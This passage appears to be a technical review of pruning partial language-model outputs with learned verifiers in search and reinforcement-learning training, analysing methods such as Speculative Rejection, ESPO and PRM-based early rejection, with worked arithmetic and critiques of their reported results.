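# Pruning unfinished language-model outputs with learned verifiers, in search and in training

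## What is cut short, what judges it, and what a wrong cut costs

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution over possible continuations. Two runs on the same problem can therefore take different routes and reach different answers. Developers use this variation in two places. When the model answers a question, they can sample many attempts and look for a good one. When they train the model by reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at each task, a checker marks the results, and a weight update makes successful attempts more likely. In both places, most attempts at a hard problem fail, and the failed attempts also use computing time.

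Pruning, which some papers call early rejection, means stopping an attempt before it ends because of the score a learned verifier gives its unfinished text. A learned verifier is any trained model, probe or prompted judge that scores an attempt without access to the true answer or test result. The policy is the language model that generates the attempts and that reinforcement learning updates. A prefix is the part of an attempt generated so far. A rollout is one attempt during training, whether complete or interrupted. For an agent that uses tools or acts in a software environment, the rollout is a trajectory of actions and observations.

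Training offers a strong incentive to prune because generating rollouts takes up much of each step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put this share of step time at roughly 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90%. The paper's own measurements on production traces gave 49%, and 58% for a variant with longer reasoning, so the share depends on output length.

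### Selection, search and group-relative training

Best-of-N, the simplest use of a verifier, lets all N attempts finish and returns the answer that the verifier scores highest. The verifier is usually an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained to score whole answers. No verifier can raise the success rate of best-of-N above pass@k with k = N, where pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

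Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven benchmarks. Averaged across the benchmarks, at least one of the eight was correct for 74.7% of problems. Majority voting chose a correct answer for 66.2% of problems, a large ORM for 68.9%, and the team's own best verifier for 69.3%. That verifier therefore missed an available correct answer on about one problem in twenty, even though it scored complete solutions.

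Beam search uses the verifier earlier, after each step of a solution. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a beam of width B: the policy samples C possible next steps from each of B prefixes, a verifier scores the B × C results, and the best B go on to the next round. With B and C both equal to 4, the search discards twelve of the sixteen candidates at every step. The verifier is usually a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score the steps of an unfinished solution.

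In training, several of the later cases build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task the policy generates a group of rollouts, and each rollout i gets a reward r_i, commonly 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than the baseline, and it sets the direction and size of that rollout's update. If four of sixteen rollouts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all sixteen fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Each rollout's update therefore depends on its siblings' rewards. *TAILROLL* (2026),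 a paper on speeding up this kind of training, builds on that dependence with the idea that continuing a straggler may add little once enough siblings have finished to support the group estimate.

### Sound so far, or likely to succeed

The name PRM covers two kinds of model. The first kind estimates whether the steps in a prefix are correct. The second estimates the value of the prefix, which is the probability that the policy will succeed if it continues from there. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name for the first kind and call the second kind value models. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, make the same choice and note that other papers use the name for value models.

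A prefix's correctness and its value can differ because a policy can recover from its own mistakes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a strict notion of correctness, under which any extension of an erroneous prefix is also erroneous, whatever answer it reaches. But value can rise again after an error if the policy corrects the mistake.

In an invented example, a policy has to count the positive divisors of 360, of which there are 24. One attempt factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, writes that the count is 4 × 3 × 2 = 22, and begins to check the multiplication. Another attempt lists the divisors, starting with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Suppose the policy corrects the error and reaches 24 in eight out of ten runs continued from the factorising prefix, but overlooks a divisor in seven out of ten runs continued from the listing prefix. The factorising prefix then has a value of 0.8 even though it contains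 a false statement, and the error-free listing prefix has a value of 0.3. A verifier of correctness would prune the factorising attempt and keep the listing one, while a verifier of value would do the reverse.

Setlur and colleagues argue that step correctness is the wrong target for both search and training, since a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. Zhang and colleagues want verifiers to detect errors, but their annotators found process errors in a substantial share of solutions with correct final answers, and the share grew with the difficulty of the benchmark. A perfect verifier of step correctness would prune those attempts. That is useful to someone who needs a sound derivation, but when only the final answer counts, as it generally does in mathematics benchmarks, each of these cuts is a wrongful rejection, meaning the pruning of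 an attempt that would have ended in success.

A prefix's value depends on the policy that completes it. A stronger model might reliably list all 24 divisors, which would give the listing prefix a value near 1. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable model can succeed from almost any step, so its success rate hardly separates useful steps from idle ones. This matters in practice because many PRMs learn from labels that a model produced by completing each prefix several times. According to *SCAN* (2025), such labels measure the potential of the completing model.

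Ranking prefixes by value alone can mislead a search even when the values are exact. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a beam with room for two holds a promising prefix, whose next step lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a weaker one, whose next step raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by value alone keeps the harmful step, because its prefix started with a higher chance of success, and drops the weaker prefix despite its improvement. Setlur and colleagues therefore add a step's progress, the change it makes in the probability of success, to the score. They report that beam search with such a verifier was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete answers.

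Predicting whether an attempt will succeed also requires enough text to judge. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the value of every prefix. They tested it on eight attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems (1,024 rollouts), cutting the attempts at increasing lengths. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen eventual success scores above a randomly chosen eventual failure; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over all problems together, the AUC was 0.958 after 256 tokens, largely because the network could distinguish hard problems from easy ones. Among attempts at the same problem, it started near chance and rose to 0.84 at 4,096 tokens. Pruning inside a group or a best-of-N pool depends entirely on ranking attempts at the same problem, so a high overall AUC at 256 tokens is weak evidence that pruning there is safe.

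Even a perfect forecast would lead to some wrongful rejections, because continuations are random. If a rule prunes only prefixes whose true value is 0.1, one in ten of the attempts it stops would still have succeeded. A failed attempt can also contain a good prefix. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes an experiment that generated new endings for truncated rollouts, and the results suggest that a substantial fraction of the incorrect rollouts were on the right path.

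### The arithmetic of a cut

Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts of 4,000 tokens each, 64,000 tokens in all, and a verifier prunes eight of the attempts at token 512. The eight survivors use 32,000 tokens and the eight pruned attempts use 4,096, for a total of 36,096. This saves about 44% of the tokens, not counting the compute used by the verifier. If each attempt has full length L, pruning a fraction f of them once at token t saves f × (1 − t/L) of the tokens. Pruning at token 2,000 instead of 512 gives the verifier more text to judge but reduces the saving to 25%.

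Generating fewer tokens does not always save a proportional amount of time. In synchronous training, the update can't start until every rollout has finished, so the longest rollout determines when generation ends. Pruning weak rollouts shortens the wait only if the longest ones are among them, or if the smaller batch lets the hardware run the remaining rollouts faster.

Repeated checks compound the risk of losing a correct attempt. If the verifier checks each attempt ten times and has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct one at each check, a correct attempt has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of surviving all ten. This assumes that the checks are independent. If passing one check makes an attempt more likely to pass the next, because the verifier scores consistently from check to check, more correct attempts survive.

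The effect of losing 40% of correct attempts depends on how many there were. If a group has only one, there is a 40% chance that a solved task becomes unsolved. In a GRPO group of sixteen, that attempt would have had an advantage of about +3.9; without it, no rollout has a positive reward and the group yields no update. If there are eight correct attempts and each is cut independently, about five survive on average, and the chance of losing all eight is below one in a thousand. But if all eight share a feature that the verifier scores low, perhaps an unfamiliar method or a habit of trying ideas and abandoning them, the verifier keeps or cuts them together, and the chance of losing them all is 40%.

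On hard tasks, a group of attempts often contains only one success. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, 56% of groups of sixteen attempts contain at least one success, and about two thirds of those groups contain exactly one. Wrongly rejecting a correct attempt does the most damage on tasks where correct attempts are rarest.

There are few measurements of how often pruning stops attempts that would have succeeded. Among the methods for stopping rollouts early that Gholipour and colleagues review, only ESPO has such a figure, 2.7%.

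### Three fates of a pruned rollout

In search, a pruned attempt has no further effect. In training, every rollout used in an update needs a reward, but a pruned rollout never reached the checker that would have assigned one. A training method can drop the rollout, give it a predicted reward, or use a value estimate in place of the unfinished part. This choice determines which tokens the update affects and whether it makes them more or less likely, so two training runs that prune the same rollouts can produce different policies.

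Dropping a pruned rollout leaves its tokens out of the update but also changes the baseline for the rest of the group. Suppose the verifier prunes eight of the failures in the group with four successes among sixteen, and the method drops them. The mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the advantage of each success shrinks from +1.73 to +1, and that of each remaining failure falls from −0.58 to −1. The policy now gets a weaker push towards each success and a stronger push away from each failure that the verifier scored as plausible, while it gets no correction for the failures that were easy to spot. Weighting the surviving rollouts can undo some of this distortion.

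A stopped rollout can stay in the training update if a predicted reward replaces the checker's result. The crudest prediction is that every stopped rollout has failed. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this prediction with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each prefix to provide a baseline. At every token, ESPO computes how far the sampled token's log-probability falls below that of the policy's most likely token. It keeps a smoothed running score of these shortfalls and stops the rollout when the score exceeds a threshold that rises with the critic's value estimate. It then assigns a failure reward at the stopping point.

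With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO scored 46.28% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, against 45.25% for ordinary PPO, and used about 22% fewer rollout tokens. Random stopping at the same rate scored only 42.4%, which is good evidence that ESPO's rule chooses which rollouts to stop better than chance. But the margin over PPO is only about one point. Li and colleagues also concede that the method biases the objective whenever it stops an attempt that was uncertain but recoverable. The policy then learns to avoid a route that could have led to the answer.

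A simple length limit can unintentionally have a similar effect. *PAEC* (2026) capped training responses at 3,072 tokens in its main experiments. It notes that a checker cannot reliably reward a response that is cut off before its answer, and that this may discourage long reasoning.

A graded forecast avoids counting every stopped rollout as a failure, but the policy can learn to exploit it. Li and colleagues, whose critic ranked early attempts at the same problem poorly, also used that critic's score as the reward. The critic gave lower scores to longer responses, even when the problem and outcome were the same, and a policy they trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. They then corrected the score for length and rounded it to 0 or 1. A policy trained on this reward, with a 4,096-token cap that left about half of the rollouts unfinished, did better on validation problems than one trained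 with PPO on true results under the same cap, and the run took 19% fewer GPU-hours. Because a fixed cap stopped the rollouts, the experiment tests the predicted reward but not how well the critic would choose which rollouts to stop.

Filling in the unfinished part with a value estimate treats the rollout as incomplete, with its outcome still open. PPO builds the advantage of each token out of differences between successive value estimates:

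δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the prefix before token t, V is the critic's estimate, r_t is the reward at that token (zero until the end), and γ is a discount factor, which is 1 in the experiments here. The advantage of token t is the sum of δ_t and all later differences, each with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ per token. At a cut, the last difference requires the value of a prefix whose next token does not exist yet. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, fills in the value from one token earlier. With the paper's λ of 0.95, the influence of any one difference fades over about twenty tokens, so the filled-in value mostly affects the end of the prefix. With λ equal to 1, the intermediate values cancel, and each token's advantage is the value at the cut minus the value before that token. A predicted reward equal to the value at the cut would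 give the same advantage, so λ determines how much filling in a value differs from predicting a reward.

The ByteDance method generates at most 8,000 tokens per step for responses that may run to 24,000. It reached 62% on AIME 2024 and took 60% less time than PPO with long responses. It resumes unfinished rollouts in the next step and trains the critic only on completed ones, so true results keep correcting the critic's estimates. Pruned rollouts, however, never resume, so if a verifier always prunes prefixes of a certain kind, the critic gets no training data on how they would have ended.

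### Stopping in order to answer

Pruning can also mean stopping a chain of reasoning so that the model answers at once, as in *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026). After each paragraph of reasoning, a small add-on network decides whether to stop. It is trained to maximise the accuracy of the answer the model would give at that point, minus a penalty for every token so far. On grade-school arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning fell from 1,219 tokens to 496, and its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. On AIME problems, where longer reasoning helps, the reasoning shrank only from 9,873 tokens to 9,190, and accuracy fell from 48.0% to 47.1%.

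OS-Pruner stops a chain when further reasoning is not worth the extra computation, and the attempt still gives an answer. Pruning, as used here, abandons an attempt that looks likely to fail. OS-Pruner should ideally stop when a prefix has almost reached the right answer, which is the worst time to prune. Stopping a chain too soon may produce a wrong answer, whereas wrongly pruning an attempt leaves it with no answer. In training, the method of *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) likewise cuts a rollout short but still gets an answer, by appending a brief sentence that ends the thinking, followed by a final answer. The checker can grade that answer, so the rollout earns an ordinary reward without a prediction of how it would have ended.

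## Scoring unfinished answers: Speculative Rejection and early rejection in beam search

A developer who wants to prune attempts can reuse a verifier trained for another purpose. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, use reward models built to score whole answers. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, use PRMs and cut attempts in the middle of a reasoning step. Both teams apply the verifier, without retraining it, to a kind of text that its training did not cover, so the success of both methods depends on how much those scores reveal about the rest of the attempt.

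### Filling the memory of one GPU

Speculative Rejection, which Sun and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, is a version of best-of-N for open-ended requests that uses less compute. Its verifier is an ORM, in this case a reward model that scores qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Standard best-of-N with such a model can compete with further training of the policy, but according to Sun and colleagues it may need 1,000 to 60,000 responses per prompt, and therefore dozens or even hundreds of GPUs.

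Memory limits how many responses a GPU can generate at once. For each token of each response, the GPU stores intermediate results needed to generate later tokens, so a batch takes up more memory as its responses grow. Best-of-N has to use a batch that still fits when the responses are long, which leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Speculative Rejection starts with a much larger batch than would fit at full length. When the memory is nearly full, the reward model scores every prefix, and the system stops the lowest-scoring fraction α. The remaining responses continue until the memory fills again, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system returns the highest-scoring response among those that finished. With α = 0 and a starting batch of N, the procedure is ordinary best-of-N.

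On a hypothetical GPU with room for 400,000 tokens, with responses of 1,600 tokens each and α = 0.5, best-of-N can run 250 responses at once. Speculative Rejection can start 4,000, which fill the memory at token 100. It continues 2,000 of them to token 200, 1,000 to token 400, 500 to token 800, and 250 to the end. In total it generates 1.2 million tokens, against 6.4 million for best-of-4,000, which would need sixteen such GPUs. But half the responses are rejected at token 100, when the reward model has the least text to score, and the eventual winner has to rank in the upper half at each of four cuts. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, notes that these cuts are permanent. A smaller α rejects fewer responses at each cut, and Sun and colleagues report that it gives higher final scores but takes slightly longer.

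The Speculative Rejection experiments used three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of user instructions. The best-of-N baseline started at N = 120, the number of responses one 80 GB GPU could complete at once, and N was doubled repeatedly up to 3,840, the equivalent of 32 GPUs. With Llama-3-8B as the policy and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N would need 16 to 32 GPUs to match. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, whose shorter responses left room for fewer rounds of rejection.

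Part of the saving may come from software, because Sun and colleagues measured compute as running time multiplied by the number of GPUs and compared their own optimised code with a standard library function for best-of-N. They gave no error bars, citing the cost of the experiments.

Reward is a lenient measure here, because the same model assigns it and decides which responses to stop. As an outside check, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare each method's responses with those of best-of-120. For Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection won 73.6% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 59.2%. For Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection won 69.4% and best-of-3,840 won 76.1%. The Llama result is better than Speculative Rejection would achieve by only imitating best-of-3,840 with less compute, which would have won about 59%. A larger starting batch is unlikely to explain the difference, because best-of-N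 had already stopped improving between 1,920 and 3,840 responses. Early rejection may have favoured responses that read well from the first lines, and GPT-4-Turbo may have rated these higher too.

### Why a score for whole answers can rank prefixes

A reward model built on a language model can score any prefix, because its output at each token depends only on the text up to that token. Sun and colleagues trust these early scores because they correlate with final scores. In their main example, they generated 1,000 responses to a prompt asking how to steal money from someone's bank account, and scored each at token 256 and again at the end. A refusal scored 2.92 early and 8.19 at the end, while a response that began to explain hackers' methods scored −1.88 and −0.50. Stopping every response whose early score was below that of the eventual winner would have kept the winner and saved about 85.5%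 of the tokens. No system can use this cut-off in practice, because it requires knowing the winner in advance.

A reader can tell these two responses apart by their first sentence, but solutions to a mathematics problem may begin in much the same way whether or not they reach the correct answer. For example, the critic that Li and colleagues trained for such problems ranked short prefixes of attempts at the same problem barely better than chance.

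Nor does the usual training guarantee sensible scores for prefixes. Reward models typically learn from pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log logistic(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other response, and r the model's score at the end of a response. The logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model can minimise this loss and still give prefixes any scores. A model would minimise the loss if it gave the right score at the last token and zero at every earlier one. If real reward models rank prefixes sensibly, it must be because of how they generalise. For instance, a refusal cut off after two sentences looks much like a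 short complete refusal and may get a similar score.

The quality of this generalisation varies. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They picked the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs when they scored complete responses, but in only 48% to 60% when they scored the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%. This result is compatible with the correlation that Sun and colleagues found, because Sun and colleagues used other reward models and compared early scores with the same model's later scores, whereas Nikulkov compared early scores with annotators' preferences. Still, a reward model that ranks complete responses well may not rank their beginnings well.

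New training can repair the weakness. Rashid and colleagues apply the pairwise loss to prefixes of every length and let each prefix inherit the label of its full response. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that one grows into a better response than the other. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for the distance between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens. Together they push the score after k tokens towards the final score one should expect at that point:

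r(x, y_0…k) = E[r(x, y) | x, y_0…k]

In the largest model, accuracy on half responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss on complete ones. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, it rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. Sun and colleagues had suggested this kind of training to improve their method. The training target closely resembles the value of a prefix, but uses expected reward instead of the probability of success.

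Reusing an ORM looks less promising for mathematics. In case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), an ORM's scores jumped from step to step with little relation to which steps were correct. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the last half of a solution's steps often changed reward scores more than deleting the first half. A prefix lacks those later steps. PRMs learn from intermediate steps, so they are a more natural choice for pruning a chain of reasoning.

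### Early rejection inside a reasoning step

Ordinary beam search with a PRM prunes only after the policy has completed the current step for every candidate. Cheshmi and colleagues prune partway through the step. In each round, the policy generates the first τ tokens of a step for each of N candidates. The PRM scores these fragments, and the search keeps the top N/M. The policy finishes the step for the survivors only, then starts M new continuations from each, which brings the width back to N. Fragments use little memory, so the search can generate them in large batches and finish the steps in smaller ones.

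The method assumes that a PRM's score for part of a step predicts its score for the whole step well enough to choose between candidates. PRMs are not trained for this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they receive supervision only at the boundaries between steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, inserts a special marker after each step and reads the score there. A 64-token fragment, by contrast, can stop in the middle of an equation.

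Cheshmi and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B as policies, and MathShepherd-Mistral-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B as PRMs. They ran both PRMs on SAT-MATH, a set of questions from the American college-entrance test, and MathShepherd alone on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They tried τ of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and beam widths N of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with M = 4. The baseline was beam search that scores complete steps. It is unclear how many candidates the search kept. The algorithm keeps N/M, which is 16 at width 64, but in the description of the experiments, the search keeps the top four at every width, so the two rules agree only at width 16.

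In the abstract, Cheshmi and colleagues claim that early rejection needs 1.4 to 9 times fewer FLOPs (floating-point operations, a count of the computing work) without degrading performance. The savings in their detailed tables range more widely, from 1.07 to 14 times. Simple arithmetic makes the upper end surprising. If a step has ℓ tokens, full scoring generates Nℓ tokens per round, and early rejection generates Nτ + (N/M)(ℓ − τ). The number of generated tokens therefore falls by a factor of

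ℓ / (τ + (ℓ − τ)/M)

However small τ is, this factor cannot exceed M, which is 4 here. A cut halfway through the step gives a factor of 1.6.

Cheshmi and colleagues also report FLOPs separately for the policy and the PRM, and the totals match those of the SAT-MATH runs at width 32. With τ = 64, total compute fell by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4, and neither the policy's compute nor the PRM's fell by more than a factor of 3.9. With Llama and MathShepherd, the policy's compute rose from 3.70 to 4.62 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the whole saving came from the PRM.

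Savings well above four times need another source, most likely searches that ended after fewer or shorter steps. The effect of τ also suggests this. τ = 128 used fewer FLOPs than τ = 32 in all forty combinations of benchmark, models and width, even though a larger τ means generating more tokens for every rejected candidate. Cheshmi and colleagues, who compare 32 with 64 tokens, explain that better-informed rejection lets fewer hopeless candidates through, so the search wastes less compute on completing them. The saving of 14 times, which occurs at width 8, may also be partly due to an unusual baseline. Full scoring at that width used 6.5 times as much compute as at width 4, although doubling the width should roughly double the compute.

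### What the exponential bound assumes

Cheshmi and colleagues support the method with a bound on the risk of losing the best candidate. They assume that the full-step score F_i of candidate i depends on its partial score P_i through an increasing function g, plus noise with a mean of zero:

F_i = g(P_i) + η_i

Let i* be the candidate that would end with the highest full-step score. The search loses it if its partial score falls below the cut-off T, and the bound on that probability is

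Pr(P_i* < T) ≤ (N − 1) exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Δ is the smallest gap between the expected partial score of i* and that of any rival, and σ is the scale of the noise. The search can lose i* only if at least one rival overtakes it. Each rival does so with probability at most exp(−Δ²/4σ²) if the noise is independent between candidates and has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Adding these probabilities for all N − 1 rivals gives the bound. The model places the noise in the full-step score, but the bound requires it in the partial scores that the search compares, and the derivation makes this change without stating it.

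With N = 64, a gap of Δ = 4σ gives a bound of 63 × e⁻⁴, or 1.15, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The bound falls below 5% only when the gap exceeds about 5.3σ, and at 6σ it is 0.008. Gaps that large seem implausible, because Δ measures the distance to the closest rival, and 64 candidates for the same step are likely to include several near-duplicates of the best one. Cheshmi and colleagues write that they check on held-out data that the gap comfortably exceeds σ, but they give no values. Even a gap of 2σ would not be enough, since the bound would be 23.

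The bound is also far too pessimistic because it counts the best candidate as lost once a single rival overtakes it. If the search keeps 16 of 64 candidates, it loses the best one only after at least 16 rivals overtake it. The true risk may therefore be small even where the bound is useless.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that the risk decreases exponentially with the length of the generated text. But τ does not appear in the bound, so the claim needs the extra assumption that Δ²/σ² grows at least in proportion to τ. This would hold in a toy model that Cheshmi and colleagues introduce for choosing τ, in which a score is a sum of independent contributions, one per token, with a fixed mean for each candidate. If the best candidate gains δ per token on its closest rival, and each token adds noise of size s, then after τ tokens the gap is τδ and the noise is s√τ. So Δ²/σ² equals τδ²/s²,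 and the bound shrinks exponentially as τ grows.

A PRM's score does not accumulate in this way. It lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between two candidates cannot keep growing, and a sign error at token 90 can erase a candidate's lead from the first 80 tokens. If two candidates share their first 64 tokens and then diverge, the gap at τ = 64 is zero.

The toy model also predicts how closely partial and full scores should agree. The first τ tokens contribute to both scores and account for all of their covariance, so the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is

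ρ = √(τ/L)

A correlation of 0.8 then requires 64% of the full length, and 0.9 requires 81%. By the formula for generated tokens, rejecting at 64% of a step with M = 4 reduces the token count by a factor of only 1.4.

Cheshmi and colleagues measured correlations above 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64, and they present these as following the toy model. But the toy model gives correlations that high only if the full text is at most about 53 tokens long in the first case and 79 in the second, which would leave little computation to save. Their other measurements suggest that PRM scores settle sooner than the toy model predicts. The toy model gives a correlation of 0.71 at half a step. A linear fit between half-step and full-step scores explained 72% of the variance with MathShepherd (a correlation of 0.85) and 63% with another 7-billion-parameter PRM (a correlation of 0.79).

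In one test, Sun and colleagues replaced the reward model with the average log-probability that the policy assigns to its own tokens. The score of a prefix is then part of the final score by definition, which is not guaranteed with a learned verifier. Speculative Rejection found responses with an average perplexity of 1.55, against 1.70 for best-of-3,840 (a lower perplexity means a more probable text), and it ran 12 to 77 times faster. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the largest speed-up to an inefficient library routine in the baseline.

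### A verifier that agrees with itself

A high correlation between partial and full scores shows that the PRM is consistent, but does not show that it predicts correct answers. Both scores come from the same PRM, and they often cover the same step, with the full score based on more of its text. If the step ends within τ tokens, the two scores are identical. The scores would agree even if the PRM responded to something irrelevant, such as a tidy layout, because a tidy fragment usually grows into a tidy step.

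A lasting bias towards some style can make a verifier look better by Cheshmi and colleagues' measure, the correlation between partial and full scores, while making it worse at judging quality. Suppose that each score is the sum of the candidate's true quality, this bias, and fresh noise, and that quality and noise both have a variance of 1. Without the bias, partial and full scores correlate at 0.5, and the partial score correlates with true quality at 0.71. With a bias whose variance is 8, the first correlation rises to 0.9 and the second drops to 0.32.

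The objection is weaker against Speculative Rejection, which aims to find what best-of-N would have chosen with a given reward model. Consistency is what matters for this purpose, since a reward model that scores answers poorly hurts best-of-N as well. Mathematics problems, however, have correct answers to predict. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* treats a PRM's score as an estimate of the prefix's value. One could test partial scores against that standard by letting the policy finish the rejected fragments and counting how many reach the right answer. This would measure wrongful rejection directly, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheshmi and colleagues report such a count.

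### Accuracy against the true answers

Cheshmi and colleagues can reply with their accuracy results, which depend on the true answers, not on the PRM's consistency. The table shows some of these results, in per cent, for the narrowest and widest beams.

| Benchmark, policy and PRM | Width | Full scoring | τ = 32 | τ = 64 | τ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-MATH, Llama, MathShepherd | 4 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
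| | 64 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| SAT-MATH, Llama, Skywork | 4 | 40.4 | 32.8 | 38.5 | 32.2 |
| | 64 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 44.6 | 39.5 |
| SAT-MATH, Qwen, MathShepherd | 4 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| | 64 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| SAT-MATH, Qwen, Skywork | 4 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 42.3 |
| | 64 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| MATH-500, Llama, MathShepherd | 4 | 46.2 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
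| | 64 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen, MathShepherd | 4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| | 64 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.1 |

Of the 120 early-rejection results across all benchmarks and widths, 66 are lower than full scoring at the same width, 41 are higher and 13 are equal. The policy makes the biggest difference. With Llama, all 45 results on SAT-MATH and MATH-500 are lower, by up to 8.1 points. With Qwen, all 30 results on these benchmarks at τ = 64 and τ = 128 are higher, by up to 10.6 points. At τ = 32, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 is lower at every width, by 2.7 to 5.8 points.

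AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On this benchmark, τ = 32 did worse than full scoring in all ten comparisons, while most results at larger τ were ties. The tables have no error bars. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, a single accuracy figure has a sampling error of about two points, and many of the individual differences are no larger than that. But the consistent losses for Llama do not fit the claim that early rejection preserves accuracy.

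Comparing the methods at equal width puts early rejection at a disadvantage, though, because it uses less compute at each width, and the saving could go towards a wider beam. On SAT-MATH with Llama, MathShepherd and τ = 64, early rejection at width 32 scored 40.8% using 14.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, while full scoring at width 16 scored 39.6% using 15.5 × 10¹⁸. With Skywork, early rejection at width 64 scored 44.6% using 19.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, while full scoring at width 32 scored 43.9% using 25.9 × 10¹⁸. The margins are around one point, but they favour early rejection even with the policy that it seemed to harm. Widening the beam beyond 64 may not keep helping, since verifier-guided search can lose correct solutions at large sample sizes.

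These results only partly answer the self-agreement objection. They show that cutting on partial scores can be as good as cutting on full scores, or better for a given amount of compute. But the baseline uses the same PRM, so a flaw in that PRM would affect both searches. Cheshmi and colleagues' tables don't include a run that kept fragments at random, which would show how much the partial scores contribute, as random stopping did for ESPO.

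One pattern in the Llama and Skywork results supports the objection. At all five widths, τ = 128 scored 3.9 to 6.3 points below τ = 64, which was already below full scoring. If agreement with the full-step score were what mattered, accuracy should have moved towards that of full scoring as τ grew, because the correlation grows too.

Qwen's gains are similarly hard to explain. If partial scores predicted full-step scores perfectly, both would lead to the same choices and the same accuracy, so a ten-point improvement means that the partial scores led to different and better choices. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection frees places in the beam for new candidates, which helps a policy like Qwen that writes long, exploratory solutions. But in their algorithms, full scoring also keeps N/M candidates and refills the beam to N, so it frees just as many places. The PRMs may score Qwen's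 complete steps badly, and scoring only the beginnings may avoid some of those errors.

Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that some rejections are wrong, because many of Qwen's attempts look weak after 32 to 64 tokens but some of these would have reached a correct solution. They also warn that early rejection may discard the best candidate in tasks where quality shows late, such as writing code with backtracking.

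## When guided search falls behind plain sampling

Repeated sampling without a verifier lets every attempt finish, so it can't discard a correct one halfway. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this method with guided search over a range of sample sizes. In every setting they tested, guided search did better with small samples but worse with large ones.

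Their policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B models that they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The test problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, where each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. In two further settings, they removed all level 4 or all level 5 problems from the training data and tested on the missing level.

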